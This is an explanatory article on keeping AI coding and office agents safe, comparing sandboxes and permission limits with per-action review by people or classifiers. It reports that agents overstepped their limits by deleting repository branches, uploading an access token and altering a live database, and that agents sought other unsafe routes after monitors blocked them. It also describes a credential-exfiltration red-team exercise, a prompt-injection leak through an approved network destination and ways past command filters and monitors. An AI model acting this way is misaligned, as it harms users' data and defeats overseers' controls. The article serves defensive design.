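# When limiting an AI agent's environment can replace checking each of its actions

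## Limiting where an agent acts and checking what it does

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking a series of actions, such as running commands on a computer, calling software tools or steering a car. People who deploy agents can keep the results acceptable in two broad ways. They can check each action and stop those that look harmful, or they can limit where the agent works and what it can reach, then leave most of its actions unchecked. Limits require much less human attention, but they can replace checking only under certain conditions, and those conditions can stop holding while the agent is running.

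Definitions of "agent" vary, as *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) points out. NIST, the US standards agency, gives one that fits most current software agents in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). Under this definition, an agent combines one or more generative AI models with "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools. The model repeatedly picks an action, and each time the software carries it out and adds the output to the text the model reads before picking the next one.

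### One repair, two arrangements

Suppose a program prints invoices with wrong totals, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix it. The job may take dozens of actions, such as opening a failing test, searching the code, editing a file, installing a library, running the tests and trying again.

Action-level oversight means judging an agent's individual actions before or as they happen. In one form, a developer approves every command. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, has a Manual mode that comes close to this. According to Anthropic, it pauses for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Suppose the agent's fourteenth request is to delete a folder of temporary files that also holds the only copy of last year's invoices. A developer who has already approved thirteen requests may approve this one without looking inside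 the folder, and so miss the invoices. In Claude Code's auto mode, now the usual starting mode for interactive sessions, a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place. Engineers call such a model a classifier because it sorts actions into those that may run and those that may not.

In the other arrangement, the agent works unattended on a copy of the project, without network access. The cloud version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works much like this. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a container, an isolated space on machines that OpenAI manages. During setup, the container can use the network to install the libraries the project needs. The system then removes any passwords or other secrets used in setup and starts the agent, which is offline by default. The agent can still delete the invoice folder, but only in the copy. If it tries to send the customer list to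 a stranger, the connection fails. The developer later receives a patch, a list of proposed changes to the program, and either applies it or discards it. The developer still needs to read the patch, because it is the only thing that leaves the container and a bad repair can do harm once it runs on real invoices.

NIST describes an agent's environment as the "locations where the system's actions take place". The boundary is the line between what the agent can and cannot affect, along with the mechanism that enforces it. When the developer approves each command on an ordinary computer, the agent's environment may include the developer's email, passwords and photographs, and the approvals have to protect all of them. When the agent runs in the container, the boundary provides most of that protection.

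### Likelihood and damage

Safety engineers divide risk into probability and severity. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) rates the risk of each hazard, a condition that can lead to harm, as the product of the two. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* applies the same division to agents, separating how likely a failure is from how much damage it could do. The most damage an agent could do with the access it has is called its blast radius.

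Checking each action mainly reduces the likelihood of harm. By how much depends on the miss rate, the share of harmful actions that a reviewer or classifier lets through. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which the safety firm Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened its classifier in response, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo built the attacks to find the classifier's weak spots, so these rates do not apply to everyday traffic. People can do far worse. In a controlled study that Anthropic commissioned, paid testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands planted among their prompts.

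A little arithmetic shows what a miss rate buys. Let *p* be the probability that the agent attempts a harmful action during a job, *m* the miss rate and *D* the damage if the action goes through. The expected loss is then

*p* × *m* × *D*.

In an invented example, an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance per job of attempting an action that would cause a million dollars of damage. With no reviewer, the expected loss is $1,000 per job. A reviewer who misses 7% of harmful actions reduces that to $70, but the worst case is still a million dollars. If the same agent runs in the offline container with no reviewer, and the worst it can do there is waste a $50 session, the expected loss is five cents and the worst case is $50. This leaves out the patch and assumes that the container holds. If a reviewer misses each harmful action independently with probability 7%, the chance that at least one of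 ten gets through is about 52%. In the container, ten attempts to open a network connection are no more dangerous than one, because there is no connection to open.

Boundaries and checks can each reduce both the likelihood of failure and the damage it causes. A boundary makes some failures impossible, and a reviewer who catches the first step of a long blunder limits the damage. Anthropic reports that training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while the damage a failure could cause has grown with the agents' abilities and access. The company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, an idea it would have rejected a year earlier. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) likewise ties the potential impact of a harmful action directly to the capabilities and tools the agent is authorised to use. An agent that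 seldom errs but has unrestricted access may therefore pose a greater risk than one that errs more often inside a container.

### Restrictions and characterisations

"Constraining the environment" can mean two things, and they support quite different conclusions.

A restriction is an enforced limit on what an agent can reach or do, whatever it decides. For example, a container with no network access blocks connections whether the agent is competent, confused or malicious. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes the benefit in terms of trust, saying that the user relies on enforced limits as well as on the agent's intentions.

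It can also mean a characterisation, which is a description of the conditions in which an agent has been shown to behave acceptably. Operators use it to decide where the agent may run. The standard example is the operational design domain of a driverless car. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines it as the operating conditions in which a particular driving system is meant to function, including limits of weather, place and time of day. A car can still swerve onto the pavement on a dry road at noon, so its safety there depends on how well it drives in those conditions, and someone must have evidence that it drives well.

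Replacing the agent shows the difference between the two. If a different coding agent runs in the offline container, the original files are as safe as before, as long as the new agent can't break the mechanism. But if the car gets different driving software, the existing evidence about dry roads at noon applies only to the old software.

Another weakness of characterisations is that describing conditions does not keep an agent within them. BSI (2023) distinguishes the operational design domain from the "target operational domain", the real area of deployment, which may contain conditions that the car's designers left out. If fog is one of those conditions, a person or a piece of software has to notice it and stop the car. Software that prevents the car from starting a journey in fog adds a restriction to the characterisation. A sandbox, which is a confined place to run software with enforced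 limits on files, processes and network connections, is mostly a restriction. But a developer who leaves an agent alone in one for three hours presumably also has some evidence that it writes decent patches.

Khlaaf proposes extending the idea of an operating domain from cars to AI systems in general, with categories for the field of application, the people involved, the ways harm can occur, and the assets at stake. Khlaaf argues that most audits examine a system's general properties and ignore the conditions of its use. When anyone can apply a model to anything, this approach leaves too many possible risks to manage. Khlaaf notes that aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than certifying "generic" aircraft for all purposes.

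*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) applies the idea to agents built on language models, and defines the domain as a certified subset of the possible states of the world. Outside that subset every later guarantee lapses, even if the agent could physically cope. In its example, a robot is able to cross a crowded hospital corridor, but hospital policy bars it from the corridor at certain hours. The definition therefore combines what the robot has shown it can do with what the hospital permits. Combining them may be convenient for a designer, but anyone who wants to stop checking individual actions has to separate them, because they fail in different ways. A restriction on where the agent may act fails when the mechanism enforcing it breaks or has a gap, whereas a characterisation of what the agent can do can become wrong while every mechanism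 still works, because the conditions or the agent have changed.

Permission scoping, like a container, restricts what an agent can do. A permission scope is the set of operations and resources that an agent's credentials authorise, and other systems enforce it. If an agent with read-only credentials instructs a database to delete a record, the database rejects the instruction. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* gives the example of an airline's customer-support agent, which has tools for looking up tickets and issuing refunds but cannot browse the internet or run arbitrary code. Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that writes to the live system.

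### Fixed rules and judgements of merit

A sandbox checks every access an agent attempts against a fixed rule, such as whether a file is inside the project folder or a destination is on the allowed list. This differs from action-level oversight, in which a human reviewer or a classifier weighs the merit of an action in its context. OpenAI explains that the limits in Codex also cover any program the agent starts, such as a package manager or a test runner. The operating system may apply these limits thousands of times in a single repair.

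Whether an action is acceptable can depend on facts that access rules don't cover. In one incident that Anthropic describes, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Administrators use such roles legitimately, but this one didn't match the request, and the classifier caught the mismatch. Similarly, sending code to a shared repository is routine if the repository is the team's own but a leak if it is public.

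Díaz and colleagues think neither kind of control is enough alone, because fixed controls don't account for context and can block useful work, while a model's judgement can still be manipulated. Fixed controls also need upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

A fixed rule also has to govern the right thing. UT Austin's lecture slides *Permissions and sandboxing* give the example of a rule that blocks any command beginning with "rm -rf", the usual instruction for deleting a folder and everything in it. The rule doesn't stop a script from performing the same deletion, because it governs only the wording of the command, whereas a sandbox governs the deletion itself. An agent doesn't have to be clever to get past the rule, since there are many ordinary ways to delete a folder.

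Products tend to combine the two kinds of control, checking actions mainly when they would cross a limit. Codex has one setting for what the agent can do and another for when it must ask for approval. By default, it edits files and runs routine commands inside the project folder without stopping, and asks before it goes outside the folder or uses the network. For its own staff, OpenAI allows connections to expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Most actions then need no review, so reviewers can concentrate on the few that do.

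### Users, agents and attackers

Anthropic sorts the risks by whether harm starts with the user, the agent or an outsider. A user may be malicious, or may run a destructive command without understanding it. An agent may do something harmful that nobody requested. In a hypothetical example from Díaz and colleagues, an agent told to "email Mike about the project update" picks the wrong Mike. An outsider may attack the agent through the tools, files or web pages it uses, often by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads to divert it from its user's purpose. Prompt injection is possible because current language models do not rigorously separate the instructions they should follow from the text they should only process, so an agent may treat a sentence in a web page as a command.

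A reviewer who judges an action on its merits often has to work out its purpose, which can be very hard because the same upload may be a backup or a theft. In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup work. The prompt included a request to read the employee's cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's built-in defences rely on what the user wants, and in this case the user had typed the request.

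A restriction can protect against a threat regardless of its source. If the credentials never enter the sandbox, nobody can steal them from it, whether the threat is a dishonest user, an agent taking an odd approach to its task, or a stranger with a malicious web page. This is perhaps the strongest reason to prefer limits to checks where limits are possible. Testing an agent's behaviour lacks this advantage, because good behaviour on ordinary inputs is weak evidence of how the agent will respond to inputs that an attacker has designed to make it misbehave.

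A boundary doesn't prevent harm from actions it allows. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own files) and could connect only to approved destinations. These included Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. An outside party showed Anthropic how an attacker could still get data out. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The network filter allowed the upload because the destination was approved. Anthropic has since added a filter that allows only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token.

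## What a guarantee about the environment says, and when it is enough

The network filter around Claude Cowork worked as designed, but an attacker could still get a user's files out. A boundary can replace checks only against the harms its guarantee covers, so the wording of the guarantee matters. Restrictions and characterisations support different kinds of guarantees.

A restriction supports a claim about every possible agent:

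> Whatever the agent chooses to do, every outcome it can reach inside the boundary is acceptable.

A characterisation supports a claim about one agent in stated conditions:

> While conditions stay within a stated set, the chance of an unacceptable outcome is at most *p*.

Testing can't establish a claim about every agent, because a test covers only the agents and choices that came up in it. The case for a restriction therefore has to rest on the design of the boundary, rather than on a sample of past jobs as the case for a characterisation does.

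### Evidence from construction

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) works out an argument from design in full. The agent runs in a sandbox and can act outside it only through a fixed set of tools. A program called the Airlock executes a tool call only if the agent attaches a machine-checkable proof that the call respects the agreed constraints. In the paper's example, a travel agency's agent arranging a family's trip may commit at most 2,000 euros and may send the passport only to the consulate. When a malicious email tells the agent to send the passport to another address, the agent tries to obey. The Airlock doesn't have to recognise the email as an attack to block the call, because there is no valid proof that the call respects the constraints.

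Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the constraints hold for every agent, including a hostile one. They first consider what each tool could do to the world, given a particular input, when none of the agent's processes is running. They then assume isolation, meaning that the agent can affect the world only by choosing which tools to call and with what inputs. Under that assumption, running the agent doesn't add to what a tool can do with a given input, so one analysis of the tools covers every agent.

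However, the proof concerns the Airlock's records, which can differ from the world. The records may show a payment within budget while the hotel charges a fee that nobody recorded. Inferring a safe world from compliant records requires two more conditions. The records must stay accurate while the tools run, and the parties must be willing to accept every world that fits compliant records. Someone has to establish both conditions for the actual tools and outside services. The parties then don't need to trust the agent, but they still have to trust the Airlock, the tools and the hotel's billing.

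### Evidence from samples

If the true rate of unacceptable outcomes is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent jobs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after an operator runs *n* jobs with no unacceptable outcome, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

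If an agent completes 300 jobs without a failure, that is evidence that its failure rate is at most about 1%. Supporting a limit of one in a thousand takes 3,000 jobs without a failure. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance per job of causing a million dollars of damage would still complete a 300-job trial without causing that damage about three times in four. When failures are rare and expensive, the operator may learn very little from a trial of practical size.

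The rule also assumes that the jobs are independent and resemble future ones. Three hundred repairs to the same invoicing program provide less evidence than 300 independent trials. Counting actions instead of jobs would be worse, since each action of a language-model agent depends on what came before it.

### Contracts between layers

A deployment may need both kinds of guarantee, and engineers can join them with assume-guarantee contracts. Such a contract is a claim that a component has a stated property as long as stated assumptions about its surroundings hold. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) defines a contract in the usual way, as a pair of sets of behaviours, the assumptions *A* and the guarantees *G*. A component satisfies the contract if each of its possible behaviours either lies in *G* or falls outside *A*. So once an assumption fails, the component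 satisfies the contract no matter what it does. For example, a contract for the offline container might assume that nobody has attached a network to it and guarantee that no data leaves. If somebody attaches one, a leak doesn't breach the contract.

Bensalem and colleagues, in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, chain three contracts together. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock, check that the residents are well and have had enough to drink, bring water if needed, and leave anyone who is resting alone. A language model turns the request into a plan, which passes through three layers:

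- The user layer examines the plan before the robot looks at the world. It rejects a plan that enters a room during rest hours or takes the robot through a bathroom with its cameras on.
- The operational layer uses sensor data to decide whether the robot is in conditions for which it has certification. Staff are carrying out a clinical procedure in Room 15, so the layer blocks that visit. The corridor to Room 12 is dim but acceptable at reduced speed.
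- The functional layer controls the movement itself. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor, and limits the force of its arm as it hands over a glass.

Each layer assumes what the previous layer guarantees. The operational layer assumes the plan is legitimate, and the functional layer assumes the robot is inside its certified conditions and under the speed limit.

Let *pU*, *pO* and *pF* be the probabilities that the user, operational and functional layers deliver their guarantees. The system is safe if all three do. The chance that at least one fails can't exceed the sum of the separate chances of failure, (1 − *pU*) + (1 − *pO*) + (1 − *pF*). Subtracting that sum from 1 gives

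P(safe) ≥ *pU* + *pO* + *pF* − 2.

With probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.99, the bound is 0.96, however the failures are related. A robot that makes one round a day could then have up to about fifteen unsafe rounds a year, even though each layer works at least 98% of the time.

The chain rule of probability gives an exact figure instead of a bound:

P(safe) = *pU* × *pO|U* × *pF|OU*.

Here *pO|U* is the probability that the operational layer succeeds given that the user layer has, and *pF|OU* is the probability that the functional layer succeeds given that both others have. If the layers fail independently, the product for the same three numbers is 0.9605, almost the same as the bound. The gap widens when failures are common and the early layers remove plans that would have caused trouble later. With illustrative values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, Bensalem and colleagues get a bound of 0.77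 and a chain-rule figure of 0.857, which assumes that early filtering helps. To use the chain rule, an operator has to measure how each layer performs on what the earlier ones let through. Standard statistical methods don't supply these measurements, because the steps of a language-model agent are not independent.

They also offer an intermediate formula, which is the simple bound plus the probabilities that two layers fail together. They call it a lower bound, but their own worked example gives 0.830, while the exact value from the same inputs is 0.826. The formula is an upper bound because it omits the chance that all three layers fail at once. Anyone certifying a system should use the simple bound.

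### Whether one layer can ever suffice

Bensalem and colleagues claim that enforcement within a single layer is "categorically insufficient" for deployed agents. They reason that the relevant facts become available at different times. The robot's designers can check a plan against policy in advance, but only sensors can show that Room 15 is in use, and only the robot's movement shows whether it hits someone. They argue that a design with fewer than three separately certified stages must either leave one of these unchecked or hide three stages inside one component.

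The offline container is a problem for this claim because it protects everything outside it without anyone reading the agent's plan, estimating the state of the world or following the agent's movements. The argument excludes such cases with the premise that worst-case limits, which are safe whatever the facts turn out to be, block all but trivial work or are too conservative to be practical. That is often true of robots, since one that must be safe in every conceivable corridor may be unable to move, but it isn't true of a coding agent that can do most of a repair offline. The claim is also hard to refute because, under the clause about hidden stages, a single component that did everything would count as three.

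A narrower claim still holds, namely that someone or something must make a further decision during the job when the harm depends on facts that become known only then and a worst-case limit would prevent the work. The proposal's appendix makes a weaker claim than its headline, stating that single-layer certification is not logically impossible under every definition.

### How misses accumulate

Checking actions one by one also gives only a probability of stopping every harmful action, and that probability falls as the agent attempts more of them. Anthropic measured a 17% miss rate for an early version of its Claude Code classifier. At that rate, if misses are independent, the chance that at least one of five harmful actions gets through is 1 − 0.83⁵, or about 61%.

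*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives a general formula that accounts for harmless actions. If a fraction *q* of actions are harmful and the check misses a fraction *m* of those, the chance of at least one miss in *H* actions is 1 − (1 − *qm*)ᴴ. If one action in a thousand is harmful and the miss rate is the same 17%, the chance is about 16% over a thousand actions and 82% over ten thousand.

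Misses are rarely independent. A classifier that fails to recognise one way of stealing a password will probably miss it next time too. In the extreme case, it either misses all five attempts or catches all five, and the chance that at least one gets through falls from 61% to 17%. But that 17% is also the chance that all five get through, compared with about one in 7,000 if the misses were independent. Correlated misses also help an attacker, who can find one gap and use it repeatedly.

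A second reviewer also helps less when its errors are correlated with the first's. If two reviewers each miss 17% of harmful actions, both will miss only about 3% if their errors are independent, but 17% if they miss the same actions.

Blocking an action can also change what the agent does next, which the formula leaves out. Ray ran an agent on 389 tasks with and without a gate, a program that blocks actions a judge model considers harmful. With one small judge model, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was absent, and 5 succeeded only when it was present. With another, the figures were 29 and 22. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, similarly reports that agents find other unsafe routes after a monitor blocks the direct one. A miss rate measured on recorded actions may therefore poorly predict what happens over a whole job.

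### What a run-time mechanism can enforce

A boundary avoids this accumulation only if a mechanism can enforce its rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop it before a forbidden one. Firewalls and operating system access controls work this way. Schneider proved that such mechanisms can enforce only safety properties. A policy is a safety property if every violation shows up at a definite step of a single run and nothing the program does later can undo it.

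A mechanism that monitors a single run of a program can enforce the policy "send nothing after reading a file." It has to remember only whether the program has read a file and, if so, block every attempt to send. It can't enforce "everyone who pays eventually receives the service," which is not a safety property, because at any moment the service might still be on its way. It also can't enforce a ban on leaking a secret, because whether a message depends on the secret is partly a matter of what the program would have sent had the secret been different, and one run doesn't show that.

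The same result explains why a crude limit can succeed where a precise rule can't. A mechanism can always enforce a stricter policy that also rules out the harm. No monitor of this kind can enforce exactly "let no message depend on the secret", but one that blocks all messages prevents every leak through messages, though it also blocks a great many harmless messages. The offline container makes this trade-off, which is a good one when the agent has little need to send anything.

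Ray applies Schneider's approach to an assistant that can send emails and make payments. A program can enforce a daily cap on transfers to each recipient, or a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission. It can't reliably enforce a ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, because something has to decide whether an email contains personal data. If a fallible judge makes that decision, the program will act on the judge's mistakes.

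### Five conditions for replacing checks

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns developers not to skip permission checks outside isolated environments. This treats isolation as a possible substitute for approval, but isolation alone isn't enough. For a restriction to replace checks on individual actions, its guarantee has to cover the harm in question, hold in practice and still mean something once the agent's work leaves the boundary. That gives five conditions:

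1. A rule about access or quantity captures the harm, so that the mechanism doesn't have to judge meaning.
2. Enforcement covers every route to the harm and is outside the agent's control.
3. The worst outcome inside the boundary is tolerable or reversible.
4. A person or a program checks whatever leaves the boundary before anyone trusts it.
5. Someone notices a broken assumption in time, or the system stops by itself.

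The conditions apply to each harm separately. In the invoice repair, all of them can hold for theft of the customer list while the first condition fails for wrong totals, because limiting access can't make the arithmetic right. A developer could then stop watching for theft but would still have to test the totals.

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, describe a scheduling assistant that may tell outsiders when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose it offers different slots depending on whether a busy period is a confidential interview or an ordinary meeting. Every slot it offers is really free, and it has permission to send every message. The leak is the difference between the slots it offered and those it would have offered if the user had been busy for the other reason. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that judges each run separately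 and never raises a false alarm detects none of these leaks. Nine language models approved almost all of the actions when they judged them one at a time, but flagged the problem when they saw two runs together.

Checking each action therefore does no better here than limiting what the assistant may send. Limiting what it may read could work. If the assistant needs to know only which hours are free, its user can withhold the reasons the other hours are taken, and then nobody has to judge whether a message reveals them. This doesn't work if the assistant needs those reasons to decide which meetings it may move.

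**Complete enforcement.** A mechanism that monitors only the email tool doesn't enforce the policy of sending nothing after reading a file if the agent can also write to a shared folder that outsiders read. Schneider warns that some ways of sending may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and whoever writes the rule has to find them all. The agent must also be unable to change the mechanism. If the list of approved destinations is a file in the project folder, an agent with permission to edit the project can add a destination, perhaps just to make a failing test pass.

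Whether a guarantee is complete depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that an agent may keep direct access to a service as long as everything it could do through that access is acceptable. For example, a coding agent that can read public documentation without going through a checkpoint needn't be a problem if its requests can't carry data out.

**A tolerable worst case.** Even a perfectly enforced boundary does not protect the valuable things inside it. Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which its models took more initiative than the user intended. In one, a model deleted branches of a remote code repository after misreading an instruction. In others, a model uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure or contents of a live database. A boundary that included the repository, the token and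 the database would have allowed all of these actions.

A bad outcome can be tolerable if it can be undone, but some harms can't be. A developer can restore a deleted branch from another copy, but canceling a leaked token doesn't undo what a thief has already done with it. Separate limits on quantity can also add up to a large loss. A cap of $100 a day for each recipient allows $10,000 a day if the agent can pay a hundred recipients, so limiting the loss requires a cap on the total.

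**Checked output.** Suppose the offline agent adds a line to the invoicing program that sends the customer list to an outside address. The container blocks the connection only while the code runs inside it. If the developer applies the patch without reading it and runs the program on an ordinary computer with network access, the program will send the list.

The developer still has to judge the patch, and reviewers miss things. But with the container, the developer can make one judgement on the finished work, before any of it takes effect, instead of judging each action. A program can help by running the patch in another sandbox and recording what it tries to access, although code that stays inactive until a particular date would pass this test.

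**Noticing a broken assumption.** Suppose an administrator connects the container to the network to investigate a failed installation and forgets to disconnect it. The guarantee no longer holds, but the agent carries on with its repairs and the developer sees no error. A monitor can watch for broken assumptions. In the care-robot proposal, the operational layer looks for departures from the certified conditions and can stop the robot or call a person. But it decides from an estimate based on sensor data, so a faulty sensor can hide a departure.

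How quickly someone has to notice a broken boundary depends on how fast damage builds up. If the fault can cost a company $200 an hour and lasts 60 hours from Friday evening, it can cost $12,000. When a customer list leaks, the whole loss may occur in the first second, so permissions that could lead to such harm should expire by default. Ciliberto and colleagues mention leases, which are grants of access that expire unless the controlling program renews them. A container's network connection that worked this way would close after the administrator's session even if nobody remembered to close it.

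## How reliably people and classifiers judge individual actions

No fixed rule catches harms that depend on what an action means, so a person or a classifier has to judge those actions. Published miss rates for these judgements range from under 10% to over 90%. Most of the variation comes from which actions the researchers counted as harmful and how much the reviewer knew about the task.

### The permission prompt

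With human approval, the software pauses when the agent proposes an action and prompts the user to accept or refuse it. In Claude Code, the prompt shows the proposed action followed by the user's options, according to Anthropic's documentation. If the user accepts, the action runs and the agent carries on; otherwise, the agent has to find another way or stop.

To judge an action, a person has to work out what it would do and whether they want that, and the approval prompt may not help much with either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which draws on 290 reports of harm, notes that prompts show commands rather than their effects on files. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Weak user review contributed to the harm in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the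 prompt gave them too little information to judge the action. Some reports involved both problems.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% earlier in the year. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if one prompt in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. The lower approval rate for plans is more suggestive of carelessness, since it shows that users are willing to refuse. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A developer may reject a harmless plan because they prefer a tidier design, but they are unlikely to have a similar objection to a command that lists files.

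*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. So a developer who reads every line of a patch may still approve the commands that produced it without close review. Knowing the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. A gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavy users may both hear of more problems and face more prompts. These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't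 represent developers in general.

The usual explanation is approval fatigue, meaning that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since users may approve an action because they are tired rather than satisfied.

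### Planting a dangerous command

A planted dangerous command can distinguish careful users from careless ones, which approval rates can't do. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

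The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Based on the published counts, adding the testers' review to auto mode's classifier would have reduced the number of missed commands only from 116 to 110. The testers blocked 6 commands that the classifier allowed, while the classifier blocked 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but 5% of those it missed. This suggests that the testers' and classifier's errors are correlated, which makes a second reviewer less useful, although six commands are weak evidence.

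The study may exaggerate how careless developers are with their own work, because the testers were paid and had no code or data of their own at stake. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% may not be all fatigue, because testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which makes them easier for a classifier to catch, and the 89% doesn't measure how often it blocks harmless work. Anthropic makes the classifier and published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

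People did much better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 people without a professional software background to supervise a simulated assistant. The assistant attempted 18 actions, and seven went beyond its task, such as buying travel insurance or reading bank transactions. Each prompt described the action in plain language. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. In another group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. That group blocked 53.9%. The model had referred all seven overreaching actions, so the participants themselves approved every one that got through.

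Yan's participants had a short session in which more than a third of the actions were overreach, so they had good reason to stay alert. They may also have welcomed some of what they let through. In the group that decided on everything, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which posed little danger. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 59.6% is too wide to treat either number as the reliability of human review.

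*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and concludes that asking for approval more often can make oversight less safe. A rough calculation with Anthropic's rates shows how this could happen. If ten of 200 actions are harmful and evenly spread, a reviewer who sees all 200 catches 17% of the two or three harmful ones among the first 50 and 5% of the rest, or about 0.8 on average. If a filter passes on only the 40 most suspicious actions, the reviewer stays fresher and catches more harmful actions even if the filter misses three of them, because 17% of the remaining seven is about 1.2.

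### How auto mode decides

Auto mode's classifier judges only some of an agent's actions. Read-only tools, such as file search, skip the classifier, and so do actions that match the user's own narrow rules. (Auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to let any code run.) Edits to files inside the project folder also skip it, because developers can review them with version control. The classifier judges shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder.

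The classifier follows a written policy. Anthropic describes more than twenty blocking rules, which cover actions such as mass deletion, disabling logs and sending internal data outside, along with exceptions for routine work. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the classifier by default treats only the working folder and the shared repositories the project already uses as trusted. The policy also treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

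Classification has two stages. First the model gives a single yes-or-no answer, with instructions to err towards blocking. The action runs unless the model flags it, in which case the model considers the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. The second stage can release a flagged action but can't block one that the first stage cleared, so it reduces false alarms but increases misses. In Anthropic's tests, the share of benign actions blocked fell from 8.5% after the first stage to 0.4% after both, while the share of overeager actions missed rose from 6.6% to 17%.

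The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to allow an action, and removes the tools' output because it can contain injected instructions. A separate program scans that output and warns the agent about suspicious content. The classifier did worse on the overeager actions when Anthropic also gave it the explanations and output.

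The classifier often can't check facts. If the agent tries to cancel job abc123 and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the ID in a query or made it up. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

After a block, the session continues, and the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach rather than a way around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

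### Anthropic's error rates

The early-2026 figures come from separate sets of actions. The 0.4% comes from 10,000 tool calls made during Anthropic employees' work. The 17% comes from 52 overeager actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what its user had authorised. With only 52 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The set also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

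In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, it treated a request to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of changes) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It described auto mode as a large improvement for people who had turned approvals off, and arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully. In August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

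After Apollo Research's testing, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier 17%, because Apollo's attacks were synthetic and malicious, while the 52 overeager actions behind the 17% were neither. The fall is still fairly good evidence of improvement, because Apollo kept back a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw. On that set, the strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks previously missed, and missed about 2% of those previously caught.

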